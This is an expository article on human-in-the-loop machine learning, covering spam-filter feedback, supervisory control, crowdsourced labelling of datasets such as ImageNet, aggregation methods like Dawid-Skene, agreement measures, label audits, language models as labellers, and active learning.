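# Human-in-the-loop machine learning: labelling, interactive learning, crisis support, and the limits of individual oversight

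## What "human in the loop" means and what it is for

In human-in-the-loop machine learning, people take part in how a computer system learns or makes decisions. A familiar example is reporting spam. When a Gmail user presses "Report spam", the message moves to the spam folder. According to Google's help page *Report spam in Gmail*, Google also receives a copy and may analyse it, and Gmail gets better at catching similar messages as the user reports more of them.

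Pressing the button supplies a *label*, the answer a person attaches to an example, such as "spam" for a message. Labels matter because nobody writes out all the rules a modern filter uses. Engineers instead give a learning procedure many labelled messages, and it adjusts a set of numbers until its answers match the labels as closely as it can. This process, called *training*, produces a *model*, which turns a new message into a score. A model that sorts things into classes, such as junk and legitimate mail, is a *classifier*.

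Sahami, Dumais and colleagues described an early filter of this type in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998). They trained a classifier on one user's mail from the previous year, 2,593 labelled messages. Many commercial products of the time had users write their own rules, which needed constant retuning as the junk changed. The classifier instead used the words in the message, some 35 telltale phrases such as "FREE!", and about 20 other clues, including the hour of sending (most junk went out at night) and whether the sender's address ended in .edu (junk almost never did). Gmail's filters work on a vastly larger scale but still depend on the button. Kumaran (2022), in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, calls users' feedback "key" to the process, alongside signals such as the sender's network address and domain.

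### From control rooms to inboxes

The idea of a person in the loop comes from engineers who studied how people oversee machinery that mostly runs itself, such as aircraft, power stations and undersea vehicles. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, defines *supervisory control* in its strict sense as the work of people who set a computer's starting conditions, adjust it now and then, and receive information from it, while the computer runs a control loop by itself. In a control loop, sensors measure the state of the world, the computer works out a response, motors or valves carry it out, and the sensors measure again. The name comes from an analogy with a supervisor of staff, who gives general directions, leaves the details to subordinates and gets a summary back. The simplest example in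 the report is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" to stop the automatic doors.

Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better next time. Only the person learns in this cycle; reopening the lift's doors, for example, does not change its relays.

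By 1999 programs could take some of the initiative and could also learn. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, an experimental assistant inside Microsoft's Outlook mail program. When a user opened a message, a classifier estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule an appointment. Depending on that probability, LookOut opened the calendar with a draft entry, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing.

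The choice depended on the likely benefits and harms. Let *B* be what the user gains if LookOut acts when the user wants help, and *C* what the user loses if it acts when the user does not. If the probability that the user wants help is *p*, acting is better on average than doing nothing when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). If a welcome pop-up saves ten seconds and an unwelcome one wastes thirty, the cut-off is 30/40, or 75 per cent. The cut-off rises when the user is deep in other work, because an interruption then does more harm. Asking first is less disruptive than an unwanted action but also less helpful than a wanted one, so it is typically the best choice for a middle range of probabilities. Users could set the cut-offs themselves.

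LookOut began with about 1,000 training messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, and kept collecting more. If the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, the system stored that message as another example of a relevant one, so users produced labels through their normal use of the software.

Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, traces the idea from supervisory control through mixed-initiative interfaces to machine learning. The phrase still suggests control, and Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to that in *Humanwashing*. In Sheridan's systems, information comes in from the sensors and instructions go back out to the machinery, forming a loop. A system that recommends refusing a loan has no such return path, and saying it has a "human in the loop" tells the applicant very little about what the human does. Wilson and colleagues accept that learning from feedback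 is a true loop, but they add that nobody designs learning loops to provide oversight. They advise asking, whenever the phrase is used, whether the person takes part in the learning or in the deciding. That is the right question to begin with, but the learning side needs dividing further, because a person who labels data in advance is in a very different position from one who corrects a model as it changes.

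### Three jobs

The first job is to supply labels before anyone uses the model. A labeller sees an example and a choice of answers, and can change only the answer. The labeller normally doesn't see the model's output, and each label is only one of the thousands used in training.

Correcting a model while it learns gives a person more to see and do. In *interactive machine learning*, the user repeatedly looks at the model's current answer, corrects it, and sees what the correction did. The spam button is a weaker form of this. A Gmail user sees which folder a message landed in and, inside the spam folder, a warning that explains why it is there. The user can press "Report spam" or "Not spam", but can't see the score, the cut-off, or how the correction affected the filter. Rahwan describes the spam-marking user as one of many humans in the loop of an "active learning system". This uses the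 term a little loosely, because in *active learning* the model picks the examples that people label, whereas here the user picks them.

Other people work with the model only once it is in use, when they act on its output or review it. For example, a bank officer who sees a recommendation to refuse credit, along with the applicant's file, can accept the recommendation or *override* it by deciding differently. An override changes the outcome for that applicant but doesn't change the model, which will make the same recommendation for the next similar applicant unless someone uses the officer's decision to retrain it.

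It also matters who makes the decision. In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) would reserve "human in the loop" for systems in which the software decides and people correct it, such as a service that recommends videos. They use "AI in the loop" for systems in which a person decides and the software assists. In their example, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a knee injury, and the software warns that the patient has diabetes. The physician may change the prescription or judge that the pain comes first, and would treat the patient even without the software. The distinction affects how these systems should be tested. Accuracy is a fair measure of the video service, but the physician's software should be tested on whether patients do better with it.

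One person can also hold several of these jobs at once. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) considers the user of an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks, such as editing files or making payments, and stops at intervals to ask for approval. In the paper's account, this user has a duty to prevent harm, as in aviation, a duty to authorise serious actions, as in autonomous weapons, and a role as a source of training data, as in machine learning. So the answer to Wilson and colleagues' question may be "both". This combination is risky because a tired user who approves a bad plan without reading it does more than let one bad action through. If the developer counts approvals as successes and trains on them, the approval also becomes a label in favour of plans that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility and have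 not measured it.

### Why keep an overseer

Labels and corrections mainly serve to improve a model. Rahwan distinguishes this from using a person to regulate a system's behaviour, and gives the overseer two purposes.

One purpose of a human in the loop is to spot misbehaviour and correct it. In Rahwan's example, a credit-scoring system rejects an adult as ineligible because someone typed the wrong age, and a person who can see the applicant's photograph may notice the error. In a graver case, the vision system on an armed drone mistakes a civilian for a combatant, and the operator, "it is hoped", sees the mistake and overrides it. The credit reviewer can catch the error because the photograph is evidence that the system did not use. When the reviewer and the model have only the same figures, it is much less clear what the reviewer would catch.

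The other purpose is accountability. If a system with nobody in charge harms someone, no one bears the consequences, so no one has a personal reason to prevent the harm. Rahwan sees no obvious alternative to holding people accountable until someone finds a way to punish algorithms. The accountable person may be at the controls, like a drone operator in a tight loop, or further away, like the programmers of a self-driving car, whose loop takes years to complete.

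A human in the loop can serve one of these purposes without serving the others. An organisation can easily make someone answerable for a system's errors without giving them the time or information to find those errors. Mitchell and colleagues think users of AI agents are in roughly this position today, because vendors and policymakers urge them to check the output but the means to do it well are "virtually absent". A nominal overseer can even weaken accountability. Wilson and colleagues read the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as granting rights to access and explanation in this area only where a decision rests solely on automated processing, so involving a person who contributes almost nothing may be enough to remove the protection.

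An overseer has the best chance of serving both purposes in a *narrow design*, meaning one in which the system has a bounded function, the people it affects agree on its goal, and the person in the loop can judge the case at hand. The first two conditions come from Rahwan, who describes systems with a well-defined function and goals that are "uncontested" and "common", such as an autopilot supervised by a pilot, where everyone aboard wants the plane to land safely. Natarajan and colleagues, writing from an engineering perspective, similarly find that automation works best in well-defined contexts. The third condition is implicit in the examples, since the lift operator can see the passenger and the owner of an inbox knows best whether a message was welcome.

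However, how narrow a system is depends on whose interests count. A spam filter is very narrow for the recipient but less so for senders of bulk mail. Kumaran wrote the account of Gmail's filters partly to answer questions from retailers, charities and political groups about how their messages were treated. Rahwan argues more broadly that a human in the loop is not enough once a system affects many people whose interests conflict, starting from cases where the conditions are not met at all.

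### Counting the errors

The same few measures show how well a system performs, whatever job people do in the loop. Sahami and colleagues tested their filter on the 222 messages that one user received in a week, 45 of which were junk. The filter caught 36 junk messages and wrongly flagged 3 legitimate ones. Here are the results, scaled up to 1,000 messages and lightly rounded.

| | Junk | Legitimate | Total |
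|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as junk | 160 | 14 | 174 |
| Let through | 40 | 786 | 826 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all cases that truly belong to the target class (200 of 1,000, or 20 per cent). *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the system flags (160 of 200, or 80 per cent). Computer scientists often call it recall. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are true (160 of 174, or 92 per cent). Medical papers call it positive predictive value.

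The same kind of filter had done better on an earlier test, catching 98 per cent of the junk and flagging no legitimate mail. But that test used mail from saved folders, and junk made up 88 per cent of the collection. The owners had already deleted many of the legitimate messages that people read once and throw away, which are common in a live inbox.

The counts also don't measure how much each error hurts the user. Sahami and colleagues looked at the three legitimate messages that the filter had flagged. One was junk that an acquaintance had forwarded with the words "Check out this spam...", and the other two were news items of little interest to the user. The counts would have been the same if all three had been job offers.

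A classifier gives a score, and someone has to choose the *threshold*, the score above which the system flags a case. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson for developers, gives the example of two messages with scores of 0.99 and 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 flags both, and a threshold of 0.95 flags only the first. Raising the threshold generally means fewer false alarms and more missed cases, so precision tends to rise and sensitivity tends to fall. Sahami and colleagues set their threshold at 99.9 per cent because losing a good message is much worse than seeing a bad one. In Horvitz's formula, *C*/(*B* + *C*) equals 0.999 when *C* is 999 times *B*, which treats losing one good message as being as harmful as seeing 999 junk messages. The figure is nominal, since Sahami and colleagues did not trust their model's probabilities to be exact. Still, any threshold implies some ratio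 between the two harms, and the training data cannot supply it. Someone has to judge which mistakes to accept, and that judgement would be very different for a service that looks for people in danger.

Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of messages that are junk, which is easy to overlook. If only 20 messages in 1,000 are junk, and the filter keeps its sensitivity of 80 per cent and still flags 14 in every 800 legitimate messages, it catches 16 of the 20 and wrongly flags about 17 of the other 980. Precision falls from 92 per cent to 48, although the filter has not changed. Overall accuracy would hide the problem, since a filter that never flagged anything would be right 980 times in 1,000. Google advises developers to avoid accuracy as a measure when one class is much rarer than the other. A person checking the flags would find more false alarms than true cases.

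## Collecting labels and checking their quality

Sensitivity and precision compare a system's answers with the labels, so wrong labels make both measures inaccurate. Sahami and colleagues worked with one user's mail and could reread the few disputed messages, but someone who needs a million labels usually has to buy them from strangers. The buyer then has to define the classes, write and test instructions, choose labellers, collect several labels for each item, combine them, and audit the result. The buyer may have to revisit earlier steps, because labelling tends to expose faults in the classes and instructions.

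### How ImageNet got its labels

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted by the objects they show. From 2010 its makers ran a yearly competition on part of it, with 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training pictures. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team collected and labelled the pictures. The class names came from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from the general to the specific. The team entered each name into several search engines, in English and in translation, to collect candidate pictures. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, to look through the candidates. Each worker saw a set of pictures and a definition of the class, with a link to Wikipedia, and selected the pictures that contained the object.

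Several workers judged each picture, with the number depending on the class. At least ten people voted on each picture in an initial sample from each class. The team used these votes to estimate how likely a picture was to be right for a given pattern of yes and no votes. It then bought votes on each remaining picture until that likelihood passed a set level. A picture in the class "Burmese cat" might need five workers, while one in the class "cat" needed far fewer.

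Programs in the competition could make five guesses per picture, and the winner's failure rate fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 6.7 per cent in 2014. The breakthrough came in 2012 with a *convolutional neural network*, a model that learns its own visual features from the pixels. Earlier entries relied on features that engineers had designed by hand. By 2014 all the top teams used such networks. Russakovsky and colleagues credit this progress to the amount of labelled training data, together with efficient software and fast graphics processors.

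In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 pictures of the validation set, which researchers commonly use as a test, and found about 12 per cent of the labels wrong. Other checks found far fewer errors. An independent group checked pictures from 80 classes and judged 99.7 per cent of the labels correct, and Russakovsky and colleagues found 5 errors in 1,500 test pictures.

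Part of the explanation is probably that the workers were asked only whether a picture fitted a name that a search engine had already attached to it, not what the picture showed. Anyone who checks their answers by asking the same question will tend to make the same mistakes. One picture labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, which a non-expert can hardly tell from the viper. Volkov and colleagues identified the snake by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

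### Classes and instructions

Volkov and colleagues began with published lists of ImageNet's faults. Contrary to their expectations, these weren't enough for writing reliable guidelines in advance. The labellers kept asking questions the guidelines didn't answer, such as whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face. Partway through the work, the team revised class names and definitions and added tags for toys and drawings, for reflections, and for objects a viewer can identify only by reading text in the picture.

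Even the basic instruction, which at first was to mark every visible object, changed. Some labellers zoomed in and marked things a few dozen pixels wide that they could recognise only from the surroundings, so the labels came to depend on how hard each person looked. The team then asked only for objects that stand out at first glance. A small pilot with cluttered pictures might have exposed this problem early, provided that the people who wrote the instructions read through the disagreements. Such a problem is harder to fix on a crowdsourcing platform, where, as Volkov and colleagues point out, the guidelines have to be complete before the work starts and are difficult to change afterwards.

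Fine distinctions are also harder to get right than coarse ones. *ATBench* (2026) is a test set of recorded runs by AI agents. Each run is labelled safe or unsafe, and unsafe runs have three finer labels for the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the harm that could follow. An automated process produced the first version of the labels. Five graduate students then checked the whole set before release, changing 5 of the safe-or-unsafe verdicts and 165 of the finer labels. Unsafe runs have three finer labels for each verdict, but that explains only a small part of the difference. A project that needs only the verdict can save a lot of work by not collecting the finer labels.

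### Who labels, and on what terms

Choosing labellers partly means choosing how to supervise them. *LSUN* (2015), a collection of pictures of scenes and objects, used Mechanical Turk workers and built supervision into the task. Workers began with 15 tutorial pictures and had to correct any wrong answer before continuing. After the tutorial, they got no immediate feedback. Of the 205 pictures in a task, 55 were for quality control, which was more than a quarter of the paid work. Three people labelled each picture in a sample of 30,000 per category.

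Workers on such platforms are usually paid by the task. *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023), a project that repeated ImageNet's labelling with US workers, paid $1.50 for ten pages of 48 candidate pictures each, or about a third of a cent per picture. To earn the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour at that rate, a worker has to judge a picture every 1.55 seconds. Someone who stops to look up an unfamiliar animal earns less, so the rate rewards speed, and the buyer has to rely on rejecting careless work to maintain quality.

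In this project the buyers rejected a task if the worker had picked fewer than 30 of the 480 pictures, or less than a third of those that ImageNet placed in the class. They also admitted only workers with a past approval rate of at least 90 per cent. Under such a rule, a worker whose task is rejected can lose future work as well as the fee. The limits were lenient enough to catch only careless workers. Requiring closer agreement with ImageNet's labels would have penalised workers for noticing its mistakes.

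There is less evidence on labeller fatigue than one would expect. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, built a system that assigns each item to a labeller according to past accuracy, mood and tiredness, and reported fewer labelling errors than when the system ignored mood and tiredness. But the labellers were simulated, and Mortágua set the effect of fatigue in advance, at a 2 or 4 per cent loss of performance. The experiment therefore shows what a scheduler might gain if tired people do that much worse, but not whether they do. *LSUN* tried several task lengths and settled on 205 pictures to balance efficiency and quality, which at least suggests that length matters.

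Volkov and colleagues instead trained seven people in-house. None was a professional expert in the subject matter, but the team included dog and car enthusiasts, and where possible people labelled classes they knew something about. They could raise doubts in a group chat and got individual feedback on their work. Their labels are very probably better than the originals. Training, time and the ability to ask questions all changed at once, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed to the improvement.

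### Combining several answers

The simplest way to combine labels is a majority vote. Suppose three labellers each get 80 per cent of yes-or-no items right, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is right in both cases, so its accuracy is 89.6 per cent. With five labellers, the same calculation gives 94.2 per cent.

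This result depends on the labellers making independent mistakes. Suppose one item in ten misleads everybody, as the sidewinder misleads people who don't know snakes. If each labeller is still right 80 per cent of the time overall, they must be right on 8 out of every 9 of the remaining items. The vote corrects scattered mistakes on those items, but the misleading ones are still labelled wrongly.

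| Labellers per item | Majority correct, independent mistakes | Majority correct, one item in ten misleads everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| Very many | close to 100% | close to 90% |

Adding more votes never raises the right-hand column above 90 per cent. Labellers agree unanimously on the misleading items, so those labels look like the safest in the set. Volkov and colleagues make the same point about crowdsourced labels, and cite an earlier finding that on fine-grained categories one expert's label is better than the average of ten from a crowd. When labellers share a misreading, money is better spent on clearer instructions or on someone who knows the subject.

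When objects are easy to overlook, accepting any object that at least one worker reports can work better than requiring a majority. *Microsoft COCO* (2014), a set of pictures of everyday scenes, was meant to record every type of object in each picture. It asked eight workers about each picture, and their combined answers included more of the object types present than any single expert's did. If workers err independently and each has only a 40 per cent chance of noticing a half-hidden spoon, all eight will miss it less than 2 per cent of the time. But if each worker also wrongly reports a spoon in 2 per cent of the pictures without one, at least one of the eight will do so in about 15 per cent of them. The rule therefore makes sense as a first pass, with a later check to remove the mistakes.

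#### Weighting labellers by their errors

A majority vote gives careful and careless labellers equal weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to do better without knowing any of the right answers. Their problem came from medicine, where patient records can contain errors and nobody has the true answers to check them against. One could count each person's errors if the true answers were known, or work out the most likely answers if the error rates were known, but both are unknown.

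The method starts from a rough guess at the answers, such as the majority vote, and updates its estimates repeatedly until they stop changing. For each labeller it keeps a table of error rates, which *CrowdAgent* (2025), a system for managing labels from several sources, defines as the probability that the labeller gives answer *j* when the truth is *c*. The table matters because labellers make different kinds of errors. One may miss half the crises in a set of messages but never raise a false alarm, while another flags every message.

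Suppose 20 per cent of the messages in a set are crises. Anna says "crisis" for 90 per cent of the true crises and 5 per cent of the other messages. Ben and Carla are close to guessing, and say "crisis" for 60 per cent of the true ones and 40 per cent of the rest. On one message Anna says "crisis" and the others say "not a crisis". A majority vote goes against Anna. Dawid and Skene's method multiplies the base rate by the probability of each person's answer:

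- If the message is a crisis: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0288
- If it isn't: 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0144

The first figure is twice the second, so the message has a two-thirds chance of being a crisis. The next step updates the error rates, using the formulas in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026). Because the truth is uncertain, the message counts as two-thirds of a crisis that Anna caught and one-third of a false alarm. Adding up these fractions over all the messages gives new error rates and a new base rate, and the process repeats. Dawid and Skene called the method "slow but sure", though speed is no longer much of a problem.

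How much Dawid and Skene's method improves on a majority vote depends on how much the labellers differ. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared the methods on simulated votes from three, five or seven labellers per item. Dawid and Skene's method beat the majority vote by six to seven percentage points when some labellers were adversarial, and by 3.0 to 3.5 when none were. The gap widened to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when labellers missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms, as people looking for rare things may well do. A cruder scheme, which gave each labeller a single reliability score based on agreement with the consensus, barely helped with three votes per item. Each labeller's own vote then made up a third of the consensus used to score them, so even adversarial labellers kept nearly full weight.

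These simulations suit the method because the votes were generated independently. If Ben and Carla had both misread the instructions in the same way, they would agree often, which could lead the method to overestimate their skill. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), which pools the answers of eleven language models, uses a plain majority vote instead. It cites earlier studies in which voting beat more complex methods for groups of 10 to 20 fairly accurate labellers, because the complex methods fitted noise. Dawid and Skene's method seems worth the effort when there are few labels per item, labellers differ a good deal, and each has labelled enough items for their errors to show a pattern.

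### Measuring agreement

When the true answers are unknown, researchers usually judge the quality of labels by how much the labellers agree. The raw percentage of agreement can be very misleading when one class is rare. Suppose two people read the same 100 messages and each marks five as crises. If they mark entirely different messages, they still agree on 90% of the labels, even though they never agree that a message is a crisis.

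| | Second labeller: yes | Second labeller: no |
|---|---|---|
| First labeller: yes | 2 | 4 |
| First labeller: no | 4 | 90 |

The two annotators agree on 92 of the 100 messages, but each says "no" to 94 of them, so they would agree on most messages even if they assigned those labels at random. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for chance agreement. If *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ the share expected by chance, kappa is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here both say "yes" by chance with probability 0.06 × 0.06 and both say "no" with probability 0.94 × 0.94, so *p*ₑ is 0.887. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.887)/(1 − 0.887), or about 0.29.

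The low figure reflects real disagreement about which messages showed a crisis. At least one labeller saw a crisis in ten of the messages, but both saw one in only two of those. If crises had made up half the set, with the eight disagreements still evenly split, the same 92 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84. A kappa therefore means little without the base rate. Cohen's kappa covers two labellers, while Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, handles larger groups and missing labels.

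A high kappa doesn't show that labels are correct, because annotators who make the same mistake also agree with each other. A low kappa may come from vague instructions or careless work, but thoughtful annotators may also disagree because their values differ, and better instructions won't resolve that.

### What audits find

Checking every label by hand takes about as much work as labelling again, so auditors usually use a model to select which labels to check. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) did this for ten widely used test sets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They flagged an item if a model that had not been trained on it gave the existing label a much lower probability than some other class. The technique, *confident learning*, also estimates how many labels to flag. Five Mechanical Turk workers then reviewed each flagged item and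 chose the old label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. For two very large datasets, they reviewed only a random sample. An item counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers upheld the old label.

The model flagged 5,440 pictures in ImageNet's validation set, and the workers confirmed 2,916 errors, or nearly 6 per cent of the set. The error rate averaged 3.3 per cent across the ten datasets, ranging from 0.15 per cent for handwritten digits to about 10 per cent for quick doodles. These are minimum figures, because nobody checked the items the model had not flagged.

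The true figure can be much higher. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports an audit of scanned documents that non-specialists had indexed for a lawsuit. Confident learning put the error rate at 2 to 6 per cent. A human review, which took seven people about two years, found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8 per cent of the test pages. The automated method had caught at most 23 per cent of the wrong ones. Confident learning treats errors as exceptions to a pattern, but when the same mistake runs throughout a dataset, the model learns it as the pattern. Majority voting has the same weakness.

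Volkov and colleagues' figure of 12 per cent for ImageNet is about twice that of Northcutt and colleagues. It includes the 3.8 per cent of pictures that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A further third of the pictures show objects from several classes, so a single label is often an arbitrary choice. Even a full relabelling doesn't settle the error rate, because the rate always depends on how an error is defined. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared Volkov and colleagues' relabelling with an earlier one by another team and found that the two agree on whether the original label is right for only 86 per cent of the pictures.

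Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels left the order of models on ImageNet unchanged. But larger models had learned the labels' systematic mistakes better than smaller ones. On the mislabelled pictures, they scored higher against the old labels and lower against the corrected ones, so a test on a dataset with more errors could rank the worse model higher. Volkov and colleagues' results are consistent with this. With the new labels, the score of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, rose by 5.1 percentage points. EVA-02, the strongest model in their comparison and one trained on ImageNet's labels, gained only 0.05, presumably because its original score had included credit for reproducing label errors.

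The damage is much greater in tests that people build by keeping only what current models get wrong. Guo ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet's validation set and looked at the pictures that every one of them failed. Of those pictures, 61 per cent had a wrong label, against 11 per cent of the whole set by Guo's count. Only 11 per cent of the failed pictures were correctly labelled and showed a single object, which is what the builder of a hard test wants. In *ImageNet-Hard*, a published test built in this way, 32 per cent of the pictures taken from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. People who collect a model's failures to study them will probably collect labelling errors too.

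Tests for language models also contain labelling errors. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, ran 114 models on seven such tests and looked for questions on which more capable models were less likely to give the official answer. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95 per cent were mislabelled, according to GPT-5.4, which pooled the assessments of several strong models. Many errors came from mechanical rules for making labels. In one item, the answer labelled as better says that women in Japan are expected to lead business meetings. Other errors were copied unchecked from older tests, and some questions had no single best answer. One model built to score other models' answers matched the suspected errors 78 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for similar models, possibly because it had seen the test items in training.

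### Language models as labellers

Language models now do a good deal of labelling. The usual justification is how often the model matches the majority of human labels, but that figure is hard to interpret alone because individual people don't always match the majority either. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed comparing the model with a person. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out each person in turn and counts how often the model agrees with the remaining people at least as well as the missing person does. The model gets a small allowance because it is cheaper, and it passes if it beats at least half of the people. On nine of ten datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The models tested were from the GPT-4o generation, which newer ones have long overtaken.

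The detailed results were more mixed. Models passed when they judged the colours of a skin lesion but struggled with its shape. In a dataset about emotional support for queer teenagers, all the models passed on sensitivity but failed on four of the ten qualities that the labellers rated. The failures often involved qualities that require emotional understanding or a grasp of the person's situation.

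The test needs the same people to label every item, which rarely happens with crowd workers. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. The procedure draws three human labels for each item and measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one of the three with the model's label and measures agreement again. It repeats this on hundreds of random resamples of the items. By default, the swap may increase disagreement by no more than a tenth. If alpha is 0.60 for the human labels, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so alpha for the mixed group must be at least 0.56. The model passes if it stays within the limit in about 95 per cent of the resamples.

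Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, 35 per cent of the model-dataset pairs passed, and with the best prompt for each pair, 47 per cent did. The best model, Gemini-3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets. The task mattered more than the prompt. All eleven text models passed on a set of restaurant reviews, where swapping one in raised agreement from 0.72 to between 0.77 and 0.79. None passed on a dataset about loneliness, where people agreed at 0.90 and even the best model lowered agreement to 0.61. Near-perfect agreement between people evidently doesn't mean that a model will do the task well. About 100 items were often enough to reach a verdict, so there is little reason to skip the test.

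A pass shows that the model fits in with a group of people, but the model may still be wrong. If the people share a bias, a model with the same bias fits in well. Omar and colleagues could use one image dataset, which also had reference labels, to check whether models that passed were accurate. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. The test is also much less informative when people hardly agree, because almost any answer fits in. The advice is to use it only where human agreement is at least 0.2.

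A model may be more useful working with people than replacing them. When GPT-4o gave a different answer from Volkov and colleagues' trained labellers on a set of difficult pictures, the labellers accepted its answer, wholly or in part, about half the time and kept their own otherwise. Volkov and colleagues conclude that people and models together do better than either alone, and that a model alone now does better than untrained crowd workers. They warn, however, that a model's suggestions may nudge labellers towards its answers, even when the screen presents them as optional and doesn't name the model.

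Crowd workers can consult a chatbot without telling anyone, and piece rates of a third of a cent give them a reason to. Hidden check questions may not expose this, because the chatbot may answer them correctly. If three workers submit the same chatbot's answer, the majority vote counts one answer three times, and kappa goes up. The replacement tests would also be less reliable, because they would partly compare a model with a model. If a project can closely supervise people for only a hundred items, the best items to supervise are those used for such a test.

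## Choosing which examples people should label

Most projects have far more data than people can label carefully. The simplest policy is to label a random sample, but much of the effort goes on easy items. A spam filter that has already learned from fifty advertisements for cheap watches will learn almost nothing from the fifty-first. Active learning uses the model's scores to choose which items people label, in the hope of reaching the same accuracy with fewer labels.

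### The query cycle

A team starts with a few labelled items, usually a random sample, and a large pool of unlabelled ones. It trains a model on the labelled items, then scores every item in the pool by how useful its label is likely to be. The team sends the top-scoring items to a labeller, and each request for a label is called a *query*. It adds the new labels to the training set, retrains the model, and repeats the process until the budget runs out or further labels stop improving the model.

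*Uncertainty sampling* queries the items about which the current model is least sure. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, describe its entropy version as perhaps the most widely used rule. If the model gives class *j* the probability *p*ⱼ, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ⱼ log₂ *p*ⱼ

With two classes, entropy is 1 when the model gives each a 50 per cent probability, 0.47 when the split is 90 to 10, and 0.08 when it is 99 to 1.

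A model can be unsure because it has seen too few similar items, in which case another label would help, or because the item is ambiguous, in which case a label helps very little. *Query by committee* tries to separate these cases by training several models on different random resamples of the labelled data and asking people to label the items on which the models disagree. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, measure disagreement as the entropy of the committee's average prediction minus the average entropy of its members' predictions. Their task was to classify words as positive or negative, and some words, such as "table", are neither. If every member gives "table" a 50 per cent chance of being positive, both terms are 1 bit and the score is 0. If half the members give another word a 90 per cent chance and the other half give it 10 per cent, the average is still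 50 per cent, but each member's entropy is only 0.47 bits, so the score is 0.53. Uncertainty sampling based on the average would rank the two words equally.

These rules score items one at a time, so the top hundred may be near-copies of each other. *Diversity sampling* spreads the queries across the pool, for example by grouping similar items and taking a few from each group. Practical systems often combine it with one of the other rules.

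### From ten labels to thousands

In the ideal case, choosing which examples to label means that far fewer labels are needed. Suppose 1,023 messages are ordered by severity, and an expert would call every message above some cut-off urgent and every message below it not urgent. The cut-off can fall in any of 1,024 places, including the two ends. The expert labels the middle message, the 512th, and either answer leaves 512 possible places. The expert then labels the middle message in the remaining range, and repeats this until only one place is left. That takes ten labels, and the other 1,013 messages are labelled without anyone reading them.

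Ten random labels would leave about 170 possible places for the cut-off on average. To find the exact cut-off, someone has to label the messages on either side of it, which takes about 680 labels on average in random order. Zhu's dissertation *Interactive Machine Learning* (2023, revised 2025) gives the general form of this result. The number of labels needed to reach an error rate of ε is proportional to 1/ε for random labels, but only to log(1/ε) for chosen ones. Halving the permitted error therefore doubles the number of random labels needed, but adds only about one chosen label.

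A single wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half of the remaining examples. If each answer has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, all ten are right only 35 per cent of the time. Asking five people each question and taking the majority answer still takes only fifty labels, and it raises that chance to 92 per cent if their mistakes are independent.

Messages on which experts are split are much harder to deal with, and they probably cluster around the cut-off, which is where the search is heading. If 60 per cent of experts would call a message urgent, it takes about 65 independent opinions for the majority to be right 95 per cent of the time. If 51 per cent would, it takes about 6,800. The number grows with the inverse square of the distance from an even split. Zhu explains that for this reason no method can guarantee the logarithmic saving on all data. The saving still holds for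 simple models if the split among experts on every item is at least some fixed distance from 50 per cent.

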